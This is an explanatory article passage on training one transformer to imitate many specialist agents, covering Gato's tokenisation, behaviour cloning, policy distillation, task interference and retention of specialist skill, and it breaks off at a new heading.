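# Training one transformer to imitate many specialist agents: what it keeps, what it generalises, and whether it leads to general agents

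## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

A generalist agent is a single neural network that acts in many different tasks. It may use the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to play a video game, steer a robot arm and describe a photograph. One way to build such a network is to train many specialist agents, each good at one task, record what they do, and train one large network to imitate the recordings. The best-known example is Gato, which the AI company DeepMind presented in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a network of about 1.2 billion weights trained on data from 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot. Researchers disagree about whether such a network is a step towards general agents or a collection of separate skills in one network.

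Readers need a few ideas from machine learning to follow that disagreement. Two of Gato's tasks are enough to explain them: playing the Atari game Pong, and using a robot arm to put a red block on a blue one.

### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. In Pong, the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a press on the controller. The robot arm receives two small camera images and the positions of its own joints and gripper. It sends velocity commands and a gripper command twenty times a second for twenty seconds.

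The agent also needs some indication of the goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out that nobody can explain a goal in words to every kind of agent (a dog, for instance), so they used the standard solution, an additional signal called the reward. The reward is a number for how good the agent's situation is at that moment. In Pong, it comes from points won and lost. The arm gets a reward of 1 at the end of a successful stack and nothing otherwise.

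One run from start to finish is an episode, and the rewards in it add up to the return. Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy, tries different actions, and shifts probability towards those that led to higher returns.

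Learning from scratch in this way can work very well for one task, but it takes a great deal of experience. To produce their Atari recordings, Reed and colleagues trained an agent on each game for 200 million steps. In their survey *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) put the training time for a single Atari game at seven days on a graphics processor, and noted that such agents usually struggle to generalise.

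### Learning by copying

Behaviour cloning trains a network, without trial and error, to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. For each situation s and action a, the penalty is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action. Training adjusts the weights to make the average penalty small. If the Pong specialist moved its paddle up, the penalty is about 0.1 for a network that gave "up" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for one that gave it 0.1.

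The formula does not include reward, so the network learns to imitate the specialist's actions in the situations the specialist reached, whether or not they scored well. Reward can still influence training through the choice of recordings. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes whose return reached at least 80 per cent of the expert level for the task, and for the robot, only those that ended in a successful stack.

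Distillation is the wider term for training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible action, as well as from the action recorded. If the Pong specialist gave "up" a probability of 60 per cent and "stay" 40 per cent, the recording would contain only the move it made, but a student with access to the probabilities could learn to match them. Reed and colleagues use the word loosely, for combining the recorded experience of fifty simulated-robot specialists in one network.

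A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training a language model minimises the penalty −log p(next token | all earlier tokens), summed over a text. The same method can train a transformer to imitate a specialist if the tokens represent the specialist's observations and actions instead of words, and the penalty is counted only on the actions. The penalty for each action is then −log π(action | all earlier tokens), which makes the training a form of behaviour cloning, as Yang and colleagues set out.

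The policy now depends on the history in the input as well as on the latest situation. This helps when one network has to perform many tasks, because the earlier part of the sequence can show which task it is doing. To act, the network receives an observation, produces action tokens, and gets the next observation from the game or the robot. Gato works this way, with its own scheme for turning images and joint readings into tokens.

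### What Gato's makers claimed

Reed and colleagues set out to test whether they could train an agent to do many tasks, and whether it could then learn more with little extra data. They also hypothesised that more data, more computing power, larger networks and an ever wider range of training tasks would move the approach "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest". An embodiment is the body an agent controls, with its own sensors and actions. The researchers expected language to serve as common ground between bodies that otherwise have nothing in common.

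"A Generalist Agent" concedes that no agent will excel at every imaginable task, especially tasks far from its training data. But it concludes that by scaling up and refining the same basic approach, "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". The experiments behind that forecast compared networks of three sizes, the largest being Gato.

The claim concerns one set of weights for many tasks, which is easy to confuse with one design for many tasks. Reed and colleagues noted that researchers much more often keep the same architecture and settings across tasks but learn new weights for each. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) took that approach. Its algorithm, DreamerV3, learns to predict the outcomes of actions and uses those predictions to improve its policy. With one fixed configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more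 than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

Dreamer is general in its learning procedure. A copy that has mastered Pong has weights for Pong, and another copy has to learn block stacking from scratch. Gato uses the same weights for both tasks, but it imitates specialist agents that learned them first. Dreamer's 150 tasks and Gato's 604 are therefore different kinds of achievement. Training on one task can help or harm performance on another only when the tasks share weights, and most of the interesting questions about Gato come from this.

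### Five questions inside the claim

Retention should be judged first, because little else matters if the shared network plays Pong badly. Researchers usually measure it with the expert-normalised score, 100 × (network − random) / (specialist − random). If a random policy averages −20 in Pong, the specialist 20 and the shared network 10, the network scores 75 per cent. Scores near 100 on both Pong and stacking would support the claim that one network can hold both skills, and scores far below 100 would be evidence against it.

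A shortfall may arise because the Pong specialist is hard for any network of that size to imitate, or because training on the robot data got in the way, an effect called interference. Telling these apart requires a network of the same size trained on Pong alone.

A score reliably above 100 per cent would show that the copy had surpassed the specialist it imitates, provided that 100 per cent represents the specialist's best sustained play. Reed and colleagues recorded their Atari agents while those agents were still learning, so a copy might beat the average recording and still play worse than the finished specialist. They therefore set the expert level at the specialist's highest average return over a long run of episodes.

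An agent can outscore people and still do worse than the specialists it imitates. Gato more than doubled the average human score in 11 Atari games, but the specialists that produced its data outperformed it. Yang and colleagues wrote that generalist agents, with Gato among their examples, perform such tasks "significantly better than specialist agents trained on single tasks", but Gato's results contradict this, at least for Atari.

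Another claim is that the network transfers to a new task after fine-tuning, which means further training of its weights on data from that task. Suppose every recording shows a red block being stacked on a blue one, and someone now collects a few demonstrations of blue on green. The fine-tuned network's success rate is weak evidence of transfer by itself, because a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations might do as well. Doing better than that network is evidence for transfer, doing no better is evidence against it, and doing worse means that the earlier training did harm. A comparison with a network pretrained only on data from the same domain also helps, since a gain might come entirely from other robot recordings and not from Pong. Reed and colleagues ran both comparisons on tasks whose data they had kept out of pretraining.

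In-context learning is a stricter test because the weights stay fixed and the network gets only a demonstration or some experience in its input. If the network played an unfamiliar game better with a few recorded episodes in its input than without them, that would be evidence of in-context learning. If the episodes made no difference, that would be evidence against it. Gato's ordinary results cannot settle this. Each control test began with a demonstration by default, but the demonstration served to indicate which familiar task was under way. This helps the network select a skill it already has, which is useful but different from learning a new one.

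General agency is the hardest of the five to define. A network would show it by entering an unfamiliar environment without demonstrations, exploring it, working out what there is to achieve, and achieving it. Needing new recordings from a new specialist for every new task would be evidence against it. Behaviour cloning looks poorly suited to producing general agency because its loss contains no goal, but a network that has copied goal-directed behaviour in enough settings might still learn something that transfers to new ones.

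Scale bears on all five, but a good result on one does not establish the others. If larger networks reproduce their specialists more faithfully, that is a reason to expect a still larger one to retain more. Whether larger networks also learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations has to be measured separately.

### Three senses of "general"

People who call such a network general may mean that it does many tasks, that it learns new tasks quickly, or that it pursues goals across unfamiliar settings. Retention and surpassing the teachers are relevant to the first meaning, fine-tuning and in-context learning to the second, and agency to the third.

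The number of tasks is the easiest measure to report, but it depends heavily on how one counts. Of Gato's 604 tasks, 596 are control tasks, and 254 of those are levels of DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks, is counted four times, once with readings of the simulator's state, once with pixels, and twice with altered physics. Stacking blocks with a real robot counts as one task, the same as a single level of DeepMind Lab. The total describes the training data fairly, but it is a weak measure of breadth.

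In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defended learning new tasks quickly as the measure of intelligence, separating skill from efficiency in acquiring it. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, quotes the paper as defining a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, relative to its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (what it has trained on) and the difficulty of the generalisation required. The definition makes these corrections because developers with unlimited data can produce a system skilled at any task they choose. A Pong score that rests on 200 million steps of a specialist's practice shows high skill but is almost no evidence of efficiency. Legg and Hutter made a similar point in 2007, arguing that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence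 lies more in how fast an agent adapts.

This has proved hard to measure. Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles on coloured grids whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, though it also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. Puzzles meant to be new may also resemble material a model was trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' number-to-colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model's training data had included plenty of ARC material. Before crediting any network trained on very broad data with learning a new task, one has to check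 that the task was new to it.

The third sense comes from Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure combines the agent's expected total reward across environments, so a high reward in Pong alone contributes little. This definition requires more than quick learning from demonstrations. A network that can master any task after ten examples might still do nothing useful in an environment where nobody has supplied examples or specified a task.

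*ARC-AGI-3* tests something close to this with small interactive worlds that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to explore, model how the world works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it, and scores higher the fewer actions it takes relative to people. Human testers could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and over 97 per cent for models from Google and Anthropic.

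Memory made a large difference to an earlier OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep. These scores show that a single model can handle unfamiliar worlds with unstated goals. But they come from large language models that reason extensively, and they do not show how much, if anything, copying specialists contributed.

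## How different kinds of behaviour become one training sequence

To train one transformer on Pong, a robot arm and captioned photographs, Reed and colleagues converted each recording into a single sequence of tokens. The format determines how much history fits into the network's input and how quickly the network can react.

### The recordings

Gato's control data covers 596 tasks and contains 63 million episodes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Most of it comes from reinforcement-learning agents that Reed and colleagues recorded during training. For each Atari game, they recorded roughly 20,000 randomly chosen episodes from one agent's training run.

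"Specialist" describes some of these teachers only loosely. One agent, trained jointly on 18 levels of DeepMind Lab, produced the recordings for all 254 levels in the data. The real-robot recordings came from an agent that could already stack many different shapes. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the teacher was a scripted bot with access to extra information. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), who built a smaller open model similar to Gato, point out in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* that a player with only a partial view of the grid may be unable to match that bot.

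The 80 per cent filter removed episodes from early in training, when agents play badly. If the expert level in Pong were 20, an episode would need a return of at least 16 to be kept. The filter seems to have removed most Atari episodes. The final dataset has 63,400 episodes for 51 games, or about 1,240 per game, presumably what was left of the 20,000. Other methods keep the weaker episodes and give the network each episode's return as an extra input.

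Text and images make up 14.7 per cent of the training sequences. Nearly half of that is plain text from web pages, books, news and code, and the rest is web pages with pictures, captioned images, and questions about images.

How often the network trained on a dataset depended little on the dataset's size. Training ran for a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens. Atari supplied 9.5 per cent of the sequences from only 1.26 billion recorded tokens, so the network went through the Atari data about 40 times. The data from simulated physics tasks with large random changes to the bodies contained 791 billion tokens, around half of all the control data, but supplied only 3 per cent of the sequences, so the network can have trained on at most about a fiftieth of those tokens.

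### Turning pictures, buttons and joint angles into tokens

A standard tool splits text into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already integers, and Gato uses the values 0 to 1,023 for them. These ranges overlap, so the same number can stand for a word piece in one sequence and a button press in another, and only the surrounding tokens show which one it is.

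Gato divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered from left to right and top to bottom, and rescales the pixel values. A small convolutional network then turns each patch into a vector, the list of numbers that a transformer works on, without first converting it to integers. Each patch takes up one place in the sequence, so an image of 80 by 64 pixels takes up 5 × 4 = 20 places.

Continuous values need more work, because a joint reading can take any value and the network can choose only from a finite list. Reed and colleagues divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 bins of equal width and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023, directly after the text. Before binning an observation, they compressed it with the mu-law formula, which they took from a model for generating audio:

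F(x) = sgn(x) × ln(μ|x| + 1) / ln(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256.

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. For a joint reading of 0.5, the numerator is ln(51), about 3.93, and the denominator is ln(25,601), about 10.15, which gives 0.387. Adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 1,024 gives a little over 710, so the reading falls in bin 710 (counting from zero) and becomes token 32,710.

The formula gives small readings a finer scale than large ones. A bin is about 0.0002 wide near zero, 0.01 near 0.5, and 2 near 100, measured in the reading's original units. The same set of bins can therefore represent both a slight joint movement and a reading as large as 256. The main text of the Gato paper suggests that only values outside the range −1 to 1 need this treatment, but the appendix applies it to every continuous observation.

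Gato does not apply the compression to actions, because in all of its environments they already lie between −1 and 1. An action of 0.5 goes into bin 768, and every action bin is about 0.002 wide.

The integers are only labels, which the network uses to look up learned vectors in a table. For observations, it also adds a second vector for the token's position within its timestep.

### What the network learns to predict

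Each timestep has a fixed order, with any text first, followed by image patches, other readings, a separator token and the action. If a Pong frame is split into 20 patches, the timestep takes 22 tokens: 20 for the image, one for the separator and one for the action. The timesteps of an episode are joined in order. Episodes are usually far too long for the 1,024-token limit, so training uses randomly chosen stretches of them.

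For one sequence, Gato's loss is the usual next-token penalty with a mask added:

L = −Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens),

where the mask m(l) is 1 if token l is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. A training sequence from Pong holds about 46 steps and so about 46 tokens that count. A sequence of plain text may have 1,024. Since the loss is a sum over tokens, text has more weight in it than its share of the sequences suggests.

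Reed and colleagues left the prediction of images and joint readings for possible later work. Gallouédec and colleagues tested it with their own model on six tasks, including Pong and a simulated robot pressing a button. They weighted the observation loss by κ and the action loss by 1 − κ. The model reached 94.5 per cent of expert performance without observation prediction and 99.1 per cent with κ = 0.005. At κ = 0.5, the extra objective hurt performance. Predicting observations apparently helps a little if it stays a minor part of the training, though six tasks are few and the researchers chose the best κ on those same tasks.

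The network also has to infer which task it is doing. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the arm, the readings and the action format are the same whether the task is to open a door or close a window. Gato gets no task label, but a quarter of its training sequences begin with a prompt, which is a stretch of another episode in which the same teacher did the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, where the finished result is often visible, and half from a random point in it.

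The prompt also helps prevent an error particular to networks that read their own past actions. Suppose the arm starts in a position that fits several tasks, and the network happens to sample a movement towards the door. That movement becomes part of its input at the next step. In the training data, such movements came from agents that were opening doors, so the network may continue with that task even if it is the wrong one. A successful demonstration at the start identifies the right task before the network acts.

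A prompt may not always be necessary. Gallouédec and colleagues evaluated their model without one and found that it still identified the requested task, even in the worst case they studied. But it failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, and they suspect this was because it confused them with other tasks.

### The trained model in action

To play Pong, Gato starts with the first 1,024 tokens of a demonstration. The game supplies a frame, the software adds its 20 patches and a separator to the sequence, and the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The software samples a token, converts it into a button press and sends it to the game, which returns the next frame. If an action has several parts, such as the torques on several joints, the network produces them one at a time, and each depends on those before it.

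The window of 1,024 tokens is small for this purpose. An Atari step takes 22 tokens, so the window holds only 46 steps, including any from the demonstration. Larger images leave room for fewer steps. The stacking robot has two cameras with images of 128 by 128 pixels, which come to 128 patches per step before any joint readings, so at most seven steps fit, about a third of a second. While running Gato, Reed and colleagues also carried over some of the network's internal activations from earlier parts of the sequence, and found that this helped even though they had not trained it that way. They name the short context as a limitation, and it is one reason they relied on fine-tuning rather than prompts for new tasks. A longer window would have required much more computation, because the computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

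The robot also limited the size of the network. It needed 20 commands a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each decision. The researchers chose a network with 1.2 billion weights, roughly the largest that could run that fast on the hardware of the time. They expected better hardware to raise that limit.

Even at this size the ordinary procedure was too slow for the real arm, so they made two changes. They cut the context to a single timestep, so the network chose each movement from only the current images and readings, without a demonstration or any record of its previous actions. They also had it produce all parts of an action at once, which it learned to do because they blanked out the action tokens in its input during training. With both changes the model ran on the graphics card in the robot's computer, but it still overran each 50-millisecond slot by about 10 milliseconds.

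Gato therefore operated under tighter conditions when it stacked real blocks than when it played Atari. The weights were the same, but for stacking it worked without much of what makes a transformer attractive for control, above all its use of history.

### Other ways to represent observations and actions

Later researchers have changed most parts of this scheme, usually to fix one of the problems above.

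Gallouédec and colleagues designed their model to fit more timesteps in its window. It uses two vectors per timestep, one for the whole observation and one for the whole action, however many numbers each contains. They report that its window holds 19 times as many Atari steps as Gato's. That figure fits better if Gato divides each frame into 36 patches rather than 20, in which case Gato's window would hold about 27 steps rather than 46. Their model also has separate output heads (the final layers that turn the network's internal vector into a prediction). One head chooses among words or buttons, another produces continuous values directly, and a third predicts images. Continuous values therefore don't need to be sorted into bins, and a robot action no longer takes several tokens.

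Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) went further in the same direction in *VINTIX II*. They trained one transformer on 209 control tasks and gave each group of tasks with the same observation and action format its own input and output networks, so the shared part never has to handle differences in format. The drawback is that a body with a new format needs new input and output networks before the model can control it, whereas Gato's tokens can represent any body from the start.

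*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plays several multi-agent games and passes every observed number through the same small layer, instead of using bins or separate inputs. The model then adds learned tags for what the number measures, which player it belongs to, which team that player is on and when the observation was made. These tags let a health reading and a coordinate share one input layer without being confused.

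Dividing continuous actions into bins lets the network represent more than one good way to act when the recordings contain several. If half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the network can give left and right a probability of one half each. A network trained to predict the number itself by minimising squared error would predict the average and steer straight into the obstacle.

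Diffusion and flow heads keep alternative actions distinct without using bins. They turn random noise into an action over several steps. Polubarov and colleagues train their head on points between a random starting point x₀ and a recorded action a. At each point, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + ta, the head learns to output the direction a − x₀. If the recorded action is 0.6 and the noise is −0.2, the halfway point is 0.2, and the head should output 0.8 there. At run time, the head starts from new random noise and follows the directions it predicts. Different starting points can lead to different valid actions.

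*$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses a flow head to control robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes. It combines a vision-language model of 3 billion weights with a flow head of 300 million, and it produces a chunk of 50 future actions in ten steps. Gato was held to 1.2 billion weights because its network had to finish running between one command and the next. Chunks loosen that limit, since at 50 commands a second, one run of the large network can cover a whole second of movement. But the robot then carries out part of each chunk without using new camera images.

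Gato-style bins are awkward for chunks. A robot with two arms and 14 action values, running at 50 commands a second, needs 700 tokens for one second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed another problem: at high rates each command is almost the same as the last, so a network that predicts tokens one after another can get a low loss by copying. In one test, a small transformer had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the number of samples along the curve rose from 25 to 800, the error grew steeply, until the network just repeated its first value. On a real robot, policies trained with plain bins made no progress at folding shirts. Gato's robot policy could not have copied its previous actions, because they were blanked out.

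They compress the movement before turning it into tokens. The method describes each second of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, as JPEG does for images. It then rounds off the small components and merges common patterns, which reduces the 700 tokens to 53. The resulting model matched the flow version of $\pi_0$ with a fifth of the training computation, but it took about 750 milliseconds to produce a chunk, compared with 100 for the flow version. *OAT* (2026) points out that the network may produce a sequence of compressed tokens that does not decode into a valid movement, and proposes an ordered set of tokens to fix this.

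Plain bins turned out to be precise enough for control, although many roboticists had taken all this to mean that precise control needs continuous outputs. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching different heads to the same kind of network. Problems arose when a head chose all its tokens at once and independently of one another. For example, if the good options are up-and-left or down-and-right, independent choices can produce up-and-right, which no demonstrator did.

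On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, a head of this kind succeeded in 27.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 38.8 per cent for direct prediction of continuous values. Adding guidance raised success to 49.2 per cent. Guidance compares the head's prediction with what it would predict without the observation, and shifts probability towards the actions that the observation makes more likely. Also letting the head revise its tokens over several rounds, so that each choice can depend on the others, raised success to 53.9 per cent, about the same as the continuous flow head's 52.7 per cent.

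These results suggest that Gato's 1,024 bins were a reasonable choice and that its usual method of sampling the parts of an action in order was useful. The shortcut used on the real robot, choosing all the parts at once, is more doubtful, although Gato predicted only one step at a time and so had fewer choices to coordinate than a head that predicts a whole chunk of steps.

The comparison by Yi and colleagues does not settle the question for larger models. *The Compression Gap* (2026) argues that discrete tokens limit how much a robot policy gains from a better vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), however, notes that direct prediction with a simple error penalty scored about as well as a diffusion head on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. It recommends matching the method to the complexity of the behaviour. If the demonstrations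 contain only one sensible way to do each task, the model has no alternatives to keep apart, so the extra steps of a diffusion head help little.

Some developers use both. The model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) learns to predict both compressed action tokens and continuous actions, but it moves the robot with the continuous ones, at 50 commands a second. During training, errors from the flow head, which produces the continuous actions, update only the flow head. The rest of the network learns about movement by predicting the tokens.

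## How much of each specialist's skill survives in the shared network

In 2015, seven years before Gato, researchers trained small non-transformer networks to imitate several Atari-playing agents at once. One group also trained networks of several sizes to imitate just one agent each. These results therefore show more clearly than Gato's what a network loses when it copies several specialists at once.

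### The first merged Atari players

The teachers in *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates each action's Q-value, the discounted return that would follow it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-values are not probabilities, so the researchers first had to work out what a student should copy.

Training the student to match its teacher's Q-values by minimising squared error worked badly. On the game Breakout, the student reached 34 per cent of its teacher's score. This is because the best action's Q-value is often only slightly higher than the next best, so a small error can change which action the student picks. If a Pong teacher values "up" at 2.00 and "stay" at 1.98, a student that outputs 1.985 and 1.99 has a squared error of only about 0.0003 but picks the wrong move.

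Training the student to predict only the teacher's best action, as in behaviour cloning, raised the Breakout score to 78 per cent. The most successful method first turned the Q-values into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. It then penalised the student for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its own probabilities were from these. The temperature τ sets how much small differences count. At τ = 1, "up" and "stay" would get 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. At τ = 0.01, which worked best, they get 88 and 12 per cent, so the student learns which move is better and also that the other is not terrible. This student reached 95 per cent on Breakout.

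Rusu and colleagues then trained one student on Pong, Freeway and Q\*bert together. The student was about the size of one teacher and shared about 90 per cent of its weights across the three games. Each game had its own small output network, selected by a label. The student averaged 117 per cent of its teachers' scores, mostly because of its high score on Q\*bert. A network of the same design that learned the three games by reinforcement learning reached only 83.5 per cent of the single-game DQNs' scores. Both scores are simple ratios that, unlike the expert-normalised score, don't correct for random play.

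The difference was larger with ten games. In preliminary tests, joint reinforcement learning did no better than chance on most of them. The distilled student, with four times as many weights as one teacher, averaged 89 per cent. Rusu and colleagues suggest that copying avoids two problems of joint reinforcement learning: scores vary widely in scale between games, and value estimates keep shifting as the agent learns. A finished teacher gives the student fixed targets on a common scale.

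The scores behind the 89 per cent average range from 155 per cent on Seaquest down to 55 per cent on Beamrider and 32 per cent on Space Invaders. Space Invaders is hard to compress even on its own. Single-game students kept 79 per cent of the teacher's score with 428,000 weights, 49 per cent with 113,000 and 21 per cent with 62,000. Its low score in the shared network may therefore be partly due to competition for capacity.

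On Beamrider, by contrast, learning the other nine games probably lowered the shared network's score. A single-game student with only 62,000 weights kept 75 per cent of the teacher's score, while the ten-game network kept 55 per cent with 6.8 million, so a lack of weights is an unlikely reason. A lack of data is also unlikely, since the ten-game network learned from 34,000 hours of play and each single-game student from 500.

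In the same month, *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained one network, no larger than a single teacher, to play eight games. The games shared even the output layer, which covered all 18 Atari actions, and the software blocked those that a game did not use. During training, the student played the games itself, and the teachers supplied action probabilities for the situations it reached. This worked better than training on situations from the teachers' own play.

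The student's average scores ranged from 28 per cent of the teacher's on Seaquest to 288 per cent on Atlantis. It reached 94 per cent on Boxing, 78 on Pong, 68 on Space Invaders and 59 on Crazy Climber. Parisotto and colleagues call this close to expert performance on seven of the eight games, which overstates the results on Space Invaders and Crazy Climber.

The result also depends on whether average or best scores are compared. The Atlantis teacher was erratic, with an average score of 57,279 and a best of 541,000. The student's best beat the teacher's best by only 8 per cent. Across the eight games, the geometric mean of the student's score relative to the teacher's is about 87 per cent for average scores and about 72 per cent for best scores. Parisotto and colleagues suspected that the Seaquest teacher, a weak player, was hard to imitate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the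 ten-game student in *Policy Distillation* beat its own Seaquest teacher by half.

### Gato on its training tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task. It scored above 50 per cent of the expert level on more than 450 of its 596 control tasks, or just over three quarters. The other eight of its 604 tasks are text and image datasets, which have no expert score.

Since 254 of those tasks are levels of DeepMind Lab, the averages for each domain are more informative:

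| Domain | Tasks | Share of training sequences | Average expert-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 9.1% | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | 9.0% | 87.0% |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated arm) | 4 | 1.7% | 83.8% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 1.3% | 68.0% |
| Control Suite, from state readings | 30 | 4.6% | 63.6% |
| Modular RL (walking bodies) | 38 | 8.2% | 62.9% |
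| Procgen (generated video games) | 16 | 5.3% | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 1.3% | 58.0% |
| Atari, additional games | 28 | 10.0% | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard games | 51 | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from pixels | 28 | 7.1% | 26.3% |

Gato's mean score across these twelve domains is 65 per cent. It kept a good part of most skills and very little of some. Its scores also varied within domains. In the Control Suite with state readings, it scored above 80 per cent on 18 of the 30 tasks and 50 per cent or less on nine.

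Images seem to be part of the difficulty, since Gato did much worse at the Control Suite from pixels than from state readings. But it also works from images in DeepMind Lab, where it scored 91 per cent.

Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games. It averaged only 31 per cent of the expert level, because many of the specialists play far better than people do.

Gato compares more favourably with networks trained on a single task. On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI task, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time, against 77 and 90 per cent for two published networks trained on that task alone with a million demonstrations. When the real robot stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes, Gato's success rate was close to that of a behaviour-cloning network trained only on stacking. For example, it was 24.5 against 23 per cent on one set of blocks and 66.5 against 66 on another.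 In these cases, training on hundreds of additional tasks reduced Gato's performance little or not at all.

### What the Atari gap shows

Reed and colleagues also trained a network with Gato's design and size on the 51 standard Atari games alone. It beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the specialists that produced its training data were also below the human average.

*A Generalist Agent*, the paper that introduced Gato, concluded that a larger Gato might do better. Oliver Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, lists this inference among examples of what looked like motivated reasoning in the paper. The inference skips a step, because the Atari-only network improved on Gato without any additional weights, so 1.2 billion weights are enough to play these games at human level. The difference was that the Atari-only network was trained without Gato's other data.

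Three explanations remain. The other tasks may have left too little of Gato's capacity for Atari, or they may have interfered with Atari during training. Or Gato may have trained too little on Atari, which supplied 9.5 per cent of its sequences. If the Atari-only network trained for as many steps as Gato, it trained on about ten times as many Atari sequences.

The scores in the table may depend partly on training share. Each additional Atari game got nearly twice the share of a standard one (0.36 per cent against 0.19), and the average score on the additional games was nearly twice as high. But the two sets contain different games, and the pattern does not hold across domains. A BabyAI level had about the same share as a standard Atari game, but Gato's scores on BabyAI were three times as high.

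Training an Atari-only network on as many Atari sequences as Gato saw could separate the explanations. If that network still beat people in 44 games, too little Atari training could not be the reason for Gato's lower scores. Training a larger Gato on the same mixture of data would then test whether capacity was the problem. Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of network and found that the larger ones scored higher, but they averaged the scores over all domains, so their results don't show how much Atari gained. A larger network might well have narrowed the gap, but more Atari data in the mixture might also have done so without slowing Gato's control of the robot.

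Even the Atari-only result is a comparison with people. It does not show that the network kept most of what its specialists could do.

A network with 79 million weights, a fifteenth of Gato's size, succeeded in 96.6 per cent of attempts across all 50 Meta-World tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with Gato's 87 per cent, which is a share of expert return on 45 tasks. But it shows that a network this small can learn 50 skills that use the same arm and action format.

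### How tasks interfere

A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. When tasks share weights, training moves those weights against the average of the tasks' gradients. *Distral*, by Teh, Bapst and colleagues, presents a method for learning several tasks together. It reports that gradients from different tasks can work against each other, making learning unstable and sometimes less efficient than learning the tasks separately.

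In a network with two weights that learns Pong and block stacking, the loss gradient might be (4, 1) for Pong and (−1, 1) for stacking. Lowering the second weight would then help both tasks, but lowering the first would help Pong and hurt stacking.

With a step size of 0.01, training on Pong alone would lower the Pong loss by about 0.17, and training on stacking alone would lower the stacking loss by 0.02. The average gradient is (1.5, 1). A step against it lowers the Pong loss by only 0.07 and raises the stacking loss by 0.005.

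Each task's share of the training data helps determine which task suffers from a conflict. If stacking supplied five times as many sequences as Pong, the average would be about (−0.17, 1), and both losses would fall, by 0.003 for Pong and 0.012 for stacking. Training share and interference are therefore hard to separate as explanations of Gato's Atari scores.

Gallouédec and colleagues set the balance between tasks by hand for their open model, which is less than a sixth of Gato's size. They multiplied the loss by 50 on Meta-World actions and by 10 on most tasks with simulated bodies, because these tasks need more precise actions. They also drew three of the text and image datasets ten times as often as the rest. They chose these numbers by rule of thumb and expect a systematic method to do better.

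The paper describes the model's control results as competitive, but the model's language was rudimentary. Given the words "My favorite book is", it continued with "a book by the author of the book." It also failed completely on a few Meta-World tasks, though not necessarily because of interference. It may have had the right skills but confused those tasks with others and so used the wrong ones.

With a second copy of the contested weight, Pong and stacking would no longer conflict, because training could adjust one copy for each task. A larger network has room for such copies, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they will form.

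### Scores as tasks are added

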